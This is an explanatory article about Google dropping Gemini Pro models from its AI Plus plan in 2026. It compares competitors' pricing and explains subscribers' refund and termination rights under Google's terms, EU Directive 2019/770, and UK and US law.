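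One difficulty with the sales explanation is that AI Plus kept 3.6 Flash, which was better than 3.1 Pro at most things. Subscribers who compared the two carefully would have had little reason to upgrade just to keep the older model.

Google may have been thinking about later models instead. It defined the new limits by model size, not version, and its email told subscribers they would lose "Pro models", without naming a version. Under the old rule, AI Plus subscribers could have expected to get the next Pro model on its release day, as they had with earlier ones. Google can now release one without having to include it in the $4.99 plan. This would save computing and help sell AI Pro, and it explains the decision better than the value of 3.1 Pro does.

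### What do ChatGPT and Claude offer?

Google's main competitors had already set limits on what people could get for free or for a few dollars. In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription, available worldwide. The US price was $8 a month. OpenAI also said it would test ads for US adults on the free plan and Go. Its more expensive plans would have no ads.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in February that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads. It had no equivalent of AI Plus or Go at that point. Its cheapest paid plan was Claude Pro, at $20 a month, and people on the free plan couldn't use Opus, then the largest Claude model.

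| Chatbot | Cheapest paid plan in the US | Ads |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| ChatGPT (early 2026) | Go, $8 a month | In tests, on the free plan and Go |
| Claude (early 2026) | Pro, $20 a month | None |
| Gemini app (October 2026) | AI Plus, $4.99 a month | No plans announced as of April |

All three companies had to find a way to pay for serving people who use a chatbot without a full-price subscription. The table shows how each approached this problem, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed their terms by October. OpenAI turned to advertising, while Anthropic charged more and kept its largest model for paying customers. For most of 2026, Google offered its largest regular model to everyone without turning to advertising, and it cut the price of its cheapest plan.

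By this comparison, Google had been unusually generous, and the AI Plus change brought it closer to its competitors. Companies often start offering their best models in plans that cost about $20 a month, as Google did with the Pro model. At $4.99, AI Plus was still the cheapest of the three entry plans.

The free plans differ in that OpenAI still let free users choose a reasoning model after it stopped routing their prompts. But free Gemini users can choose an effort level, so the two plans may feel similar.

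### Is the whole industry under pressure?

The shortage affected other companies too. Ashkenazi said in July that Google was working under supply constraints "just like the rest of the industry". EconoTimes reported on November 1 that Intel had been unable to ship as many chips as customers wanted because of shortages of memory, packaging and other components. Packaging is the step in which a manufacturer connects finished chips to each other and to their memory. A company can't overcome shortages like these just by spending more, because its competitors are trying to buy the same parts.

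Google can also pass higher prices for parts on to customers. When an analyst asked in July about supply chain inflation, Pichai said that Google considers rising input costs when it prices its products. He was discussing returns on investment in general, not the Gemini app, but offering fewer models at the same price has much the same effect as a price increase.

Even so, Google had other ways to respond to the shortage. It could have introduced ads in the app, raised the price of AI Plus, lowered everyone's usage limits, sold fewer chips or signed fewer cloud contracts. Instead, it limited the models on its two cheapest plans. Google could do this more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because it doesn't depend on chatbot subscriptions for most of its income. If some AI Plus subscribers cancel, the lost revenue will be small compared with the $30.7 billion that Google's cloud business brought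 in during the third quarter. That business was still short of computing capacity a few months earlier.

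## What can someone do who had already paid for AI Plus?

Subscribers can keep the plan, upgrade, cancel, or pay for the Pro model separately through the developer service. Google doesn't appear to have offered refunds or let annual subscribers keep the Pro model until renewal. Consumers in the EU have a reasonable case for ending the contract early and getting a refund for the unused months, but they may have to act by December 13.

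### What annual subscribers complained about

A monthly subscriber who no longer wanted AI Plus could stop paying within weeks. Annual subscribers had paid in advance for a plan that included the Pro model, and Google removed the model before their year was over. Hawkins reported in October that some of them had gone on Reddit to call the one-year plans a scam. Others wrote that the Pro model was the only reason to buy AI Plus, and one longtime user planned to switch to Claude and DeepSeek.

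Some subscribers may also have paid more than the current price. Google cut the price in June, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that existing subscribers would pay the lower price from their next renewal. Anyone who had bought an annual subscription before the cut would have paid the old price for a plan that lost its best-known model before their year was over.

Other users replied that Flash is enough for most things. They have a good point, given how well 3.6 Flash compares with 3.1 Pro. But an annual subscriber could have expected to get any new Pro model Google released during the year.

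These posts are only examples. Unhappy subscribers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and there doesn't seem to be a survey of AI Plus subscribers.

### What Google had advertised

Google advertised the Pro model prominently. In May, its plan page listed "More access to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Research in Gemini" as the first AI feature of AI Plus, and also listed more access to Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode.

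Google advertised "more access" without promising a number of prompts or a period of time, so it could have lowered the limit without contradicting the advertisement. Removing the model altogether is harder to reconcile with that wording. By November 9, the plan page listed only Flash for AI Plus, according to Ammon News' *Google AI Plus loses Gemini Pro models on November 13*, reposted from the technology site Notebookcheck.

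### Google's terms on cancellation and refunds

Google sells AI Plus through Google One, which has its own terms. In the October 1 version, Google (2026) states that people who cancel will normally keep their plan until the end of the billing period. An annual subscriber could therefore keep the plan for most of a year after canceling.

The same terms protect subscribers better against price increases than against lost features. Google must give at least 30 days' notice of a price increase and can apply it only to later payments, so someone who has paid for a year won't pay more until renewal. The terms contain no similar promise about the features in a plan.

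Refunds are also limited. According to Google's *Purchase, cancellation & refund policies*, storage plans are non-refundable in most countries, and people who cancel keep the storage they bought for the rest of the subscription. That reason for refusing refunds doesn't fit the Pro model well, because AI Plus subscribers lost access to it before their subscriptions ended.

Subscribers have to ask for a refund from the company that sold them the plan, which may be Google, Apple or another company, such as a phone operator. The refund rules differ for purchases through Google Play and Apple's App Store, and for purchases in Israel. Google acknowledges that its terms can't take away rights that consumers have by law.

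### Did Google make an exception for annual subscribers?

Someone who had already paid for AI Plus can probably do little about the limits. Sharma's account of the email mentions no exception for annual plans, and Google had announced no compensation by November 9. Google's support staff may have refunded some people who asked, but there don't seem to be any reports of this.

Google has been more generous before. It gave some Google One subscribers in the UK about a year's notice that they would lose Google Home Premium and Fitbit Premium in October 2026, and offered them AI Pro at half price for 12 months, according to TechRadar's *My Google One subscription is losing two big features*.

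Complaining on Google's developer forum is unlikely to produce a refund. Earlier in 2026, an AI Pro subscriber posted a formal complaint there about new limits, asking whether Google considered them a material change, what notice it had given and how it would put things right (Lubos_Hurban, in *Template*). The reply was only that someone had passed the feedback to an internal team. The same questions would be useful in a complaint to the seller.

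### When can a company change a digital service under EU law?

For EU consumers, Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) addresses this situation. Member states apply the directive through their own laws. The article sets conditions for changing a digital service that a company supplies over a period of time, if the change goes beyond keeping the service up to the standard in the contract.

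| Condition | How it applies to AI Plus |
| :--- | :--- |
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it | Google's terms allow it to remove features and list several reasons, but Google hasn't said which one applies |
| The consumer pays nothing extra for the change | Google didn't raise the price of AI Plus |
| The company informs the consumer clearly | Google's email named the Pro models and the date |
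| If the harm is more than minor, the company also gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, and explains the right to end the contract | Google sent an email about 30 days ahead, but it is unclear whether EU subscribers got the required explanation |

The explanation matters because ending a contract under Article 19 is different from an ordinary cancellation. Ammon News reports that Google told subscribers they could manage or cancel their subscription at any time, which an annual subscriber could easily take to mean the usual cancellation, without a refund. But the published email may have been the American version, and Google may have sent EU subscribers a different one.

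If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the consumer can end the contract free of charge. They have 30 days from the notice or the change, whichever is later. Assuming Google removed the Pro model on November 13 as planned, most subscribers have until December 13.

The company then has to refund the money paid in advance for the remaining time. Suppose someone paid €60, an invented price, for a year of AI Plus starting on July 13, and ends the contract on December 13. Seven of the 12 months are left, so the refund is

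€60 × 7/12 = €35

With an ordinary cancellation, the same person would get no money back but could use AI Plus until July.

Under Article 19, consumers can't end the contract because of a change if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. Google could have met this condition by letting annual subscribers keep the Pro model until renewal.

### Is losing the Pro model more than a minor change?

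Losing the Pro model is probably more than a minor change, though no court seems to have ruled on it. Google advertised the model at the top of AI Plus's AI features, then removed it completely. In Germany, the cheapest plan that includes it costs €21.99 a month, compared with €4.99 for AI Plus, so Google would have difficulty arguing that the loss is minor.

Google's best argument is that subscribers can still do almost everything they could before. They have Flash, which is better than 3.1 Pro at most tasks, and they keep their old chats, storage and usage limit. Under the directive's preamble, the harm has to be judged objectively, taking into account what is normal for services of the same type, so it matters less that one subscriber bought AI Plus only for the Pro model. Google could also point out that chatbot plans costing about €5 a month don't normally include a company's most capable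 model.

The subscriber's case seems stronger overall, because Article 19 protects access to a service as well as its usefulness, and AI Plus subscribers have no access to Pro.

A subscriber could also dispute Google's reason for the limits. In its terms for the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, Google (2026) lists valid reasons for changing a service, such as new technology and changes in the number of people using it. A computing shortage caused by growing demand might fit, but a wish to sell more AI Pro plans wouldn't. However, Google also describes adding and removing features as part of the "continual evolution" of its services, which a subscriber could argue is too vague to count as a valid reason.

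EEA subscribers can also rely on Google's terms. Google promises to email them about harmful changes and to tell them of their right to end the contract if the harm is more than minor. Those terms took effect on July 30, but Google (2024) made the same promise in an earlier version, so the promise should also cover people who subscribed before then.

A subscriber who wants to use this right should write to the seller and to Google, saying that they are ending the contract because they lost the Pro model and asking for a refund for the remaining months. Using only the cancel button could look like an ordinary cancellation. If Google refuses, the subscriber can go to a local court. Compensation beyond the refund depends on national law, according to ECC Finland's *Digital content and services*, a guide from the Finnish branch of a network that helps consumers with cross-border disputes.

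### Does the EU rule cover free users?

The directive may also protect free users, because it covers some services that people pay for with personal data instead of money. The main exception is for companies that use the data only to provide the service or to meet legal requirements. Google seems to use it for more than that. In its 2024 terms, Google told European users that it used their data to show them ads and improve its products.

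If the directive applies, Google may have handled the change worse for free users than for subscribers, because it disclosed the change on a support page and doesn't appear to have emailed free users. But free users would gain little from the right to end the contract, since they have no payment to get back and can stop using the app at any time.

### What are the rules in the UK and the US?

The directive doesn't apply in the UK, which left the EU before member states had to put it into effect. UK consumers instead have the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to match its description, even after the company changes the content. If it doesn't match, a consumer may be able to get part of the price back. An AI Plus subscriber could argue that a plan sold with "more access" to the Pro model no longer matches its description. Google might reply that a chatbot is a service,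 and the act has different rules for services.

UK subscribers can also check their version of Google's terms. It may include some of the same promises, because Google (2024) published a single summary of its new terms for the EEA and the UK.

American subscribers are in a weaker position. In its US terms, Google (2026) promises reasonable advance notice of material changes that harm users, but doesn't give them a right to end the contract and get a refund. It provides its services "as is" and generally limits its liability to $200 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. That would cover a year of AI Plus, about $60, but subscribers have to bring disputes in Santa Clara County, California, which is hardly worth doing for that amount.

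Federal and state laws against deceptive business practices still apply. A subscriber would probably need to show that Google's advertising was misleading when they bought the plan. This would be easier if Google was already planning to remove the Pro model then, but there is no public evidence of when it decided to do so.

### Should you stay, upgrade, cancel or pay per use?

Staying on AI Plus makes sense for people who mainly use Flash or the storage. They keep the plan's higher limits and extras, such as AI features in Gmail. Ammon News suggests checking how often you chose Pro in recent weeks. An annual subscriber who can't get a refund loses nothing by using the plan until it ends, and can turn off renewal now.

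Upgrading to AI Pro is worth considering for people who do difficult work with Gemini most days, especially programming or work with very long documents. The newer models and the larger context window are better reasons to pay $15 more a month than access to 3.1 Pro. Paying monthly is safer, since Google has now removed a main feature partway through people's annual subscriptions. Discounts are also worth looking for, since Google advertised up to 50% off some AI plans for Black Friday.

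Students with a free AI Plus plan should be careful about upgrading to AI Pro. *Google AI Pro upgrades are turning into a costly headache* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in late October that Google had cancelled and refunded some students' discounted AI Pro plans without being asked. The students also lost their free AI Plus plans, and Google's rules may prevent them from getting them back. Google's support staff had passed some cases on for further checks but hadn't confirmed a fix.

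Cancelling suits people who subscribed mainly for the Pro model and don't need the storage. Before the plan ends, they should check that their files and email fit within the free 15 GB, and warn any family members who share the plan. They should also cancel the subscription rather than delete Google One, because deleting it may end their access immediately.

Paying per use best suits someone who is comfortable with developer tools and has only a few hard questions a month. If a question to the Pro model cost 5 cents (an invented figure), the $15 saved by not upgrading would pay for 300 questions. Long chats cost more, so a spending limit is a good idea. It also helps to check that the model is available before setting up payment, because in July an AI Pro subscriber reported that the Pro model had disappeared from the list in AI Studio, leaving only Flash and Flash-Lite (Dav_Ide, in *Google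 AI Pro subscriber*).
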